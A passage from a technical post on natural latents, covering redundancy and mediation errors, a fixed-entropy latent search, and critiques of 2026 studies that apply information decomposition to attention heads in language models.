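If all three are small, each variable is an approximate stochastic natural latent over the other two, so Lorell's theorem applies.

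For example, let A, B and C record whether a feature is on in three separately processed parts of a document. Suppose the document has the feature half the time, and each reading is independently wrong 1% of the time. Each of the three errors is then 0.041 bits, which is small compared with the 0.86 bits of mutual information between any two readings, so the triple passes.

Comparing the errors with the shared information is essential, because three unrelated variables have errors of zero and would otherwise pass. Three duplicates of one neuron would also pass, which is correct but uninteresting.

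On/off variables suit this test because their plug-in bias is small, about 0.0001 nats with 10,000 samples, compared with 0.09 in the earlier example. The drawback is that 1000 features form 166 million triples. Whole activation vectors would be a poor choice because every triple would pass. When every sample of C is unique, the plug-in estimate of I(A; B | C) is zero, and the same holds for the other two errors.

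### Searching at a fixed entropy

One can also train a network to output a latent that is a function of the observables. At a fixed entropy H(Λ), the latent with the largest sum I(X1; Λ) + I(X2; Λ) is the best mediator, by the earlier formula for total correlation. It also has the smallest total redundancy error, which is 2H(Λ) minus that sum.

Take two strings that share their first k bits and are otherwise independent, and consider latents with an entropy of 1 bit:

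| Latent | Sum of information | Total redundancy error | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared bit | 2 | 0 | k − 1 |
| A bit that only X1 has | 1 | 1 | k |
| Exclusive-or of a private bit from each string | 0 | 2 | k + 1 |

Rewriting the mediation error with conditional entropies shows which parts are easy to estimate:

I(X1; X2 | Λ) = I(X1; X2) − H(Λ) + H(Λ | X1) + H(Λ | X2)

If Λ has a few discrete values, counting gives H(Λ) and classifiers give the last two terms. Only I(X1; X2) is hard to estimate, and it doesn't depend on the latent. One can therefore rank candidate mediators without knowing how large any of their errors is. To carry out the search:

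1. Fix the number of values and a target entropy.
2. Train a network that computes Λ from both observables, together with two classifiers that predict Λ from one observable each.
3. Adjust all three to reduce the classifiers' losses while keeping H(Λ) at the target.
4. Repeat with other entropies and compare the errors on new data.

*Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs* shows that the entropies worth trying lie between that of the largest exact redund and that of the smallest exact mediator, where the redundancy and mediation errors trade off. Below this range, one can add shared information without any redundancy error, and above it, one can remove information without any mediation error. For the noisy-copy pair, the range is 0 to 1 bit. The lower end will usually be zero in practice, since most noisy data have no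 exact redund except a constant.

### Redundancy and synergy in language models

Several studies from 2026 measured redundancy and synergy between parts of language models. They use the same terms as partial information decomposition, but most don't estimate the errors of a natural latent.

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) treats attention heads, the units that move information between words, as nodes in a network. The researchers gave several models, including Gemma 3 4B, prompts from six categories of cognitive task and recorded the length of each head's output vector at every token. For each pair of heads, they decomposed the information that the pair's current activity gives about its activity at the next step. They then ranked the heads from most redundant to most synergistic. Middle layers were the most synergistic, while early and late layers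 were mostly redundant. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that disabling synergistic heads disproportionately harmed performance on complex tasks.

The ablation result suggests that the ranking reflects something real. But the target is the future activity of the same two heads, not a latent such as a topic, so the scores don't show whether either head alone reveals any particular concept. Recording only the length of a head's output also discards its direction, so the recorded value would not change if the output reversed. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) scores heads similarly, by subtracting a redundancy score from a synergy score, and has the same limitation.

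*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) is closer to the three-variable test. It scores groups of heads in GPT-2, BERT and a third model by how much information they share beyond what their smaller subgroups account for. Every triple had a negative score, which the paper interprets as redundancy. If the shared information is total correlation, the score for heads A, B and C is

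I(A; B | C) − I(A; B)

A negative value means that C accounts for some of the dependence between A and B, but C must account for nearly all of it to be a natural latent.

The BERT scores may also be an artifact of the estimator. The scores for pairs of heads in BERT's first layer were nearly all 6.215, which is ln 500 to three decimal places. A plug-in estimate would reach this value with 500 samples, each in its own bin. The triple scores would then be negative automatically, because I(A; B | C) would be zero. The match may be a coincidence, and the GPT-2 scores varied between pairs, but running the same estimator on shuffled data would settle the question.

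*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) and *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) both use a single target, as the natural latent conditions do. They use the definition of Bertschinger and colleagues to split the information that two sources give about the target into four parts. If the sources are X1 and X2 and the target is Λ, the four parts are enough to calculate both stochastic redundancy errors, but the mediation error also requires I(X1; X2).
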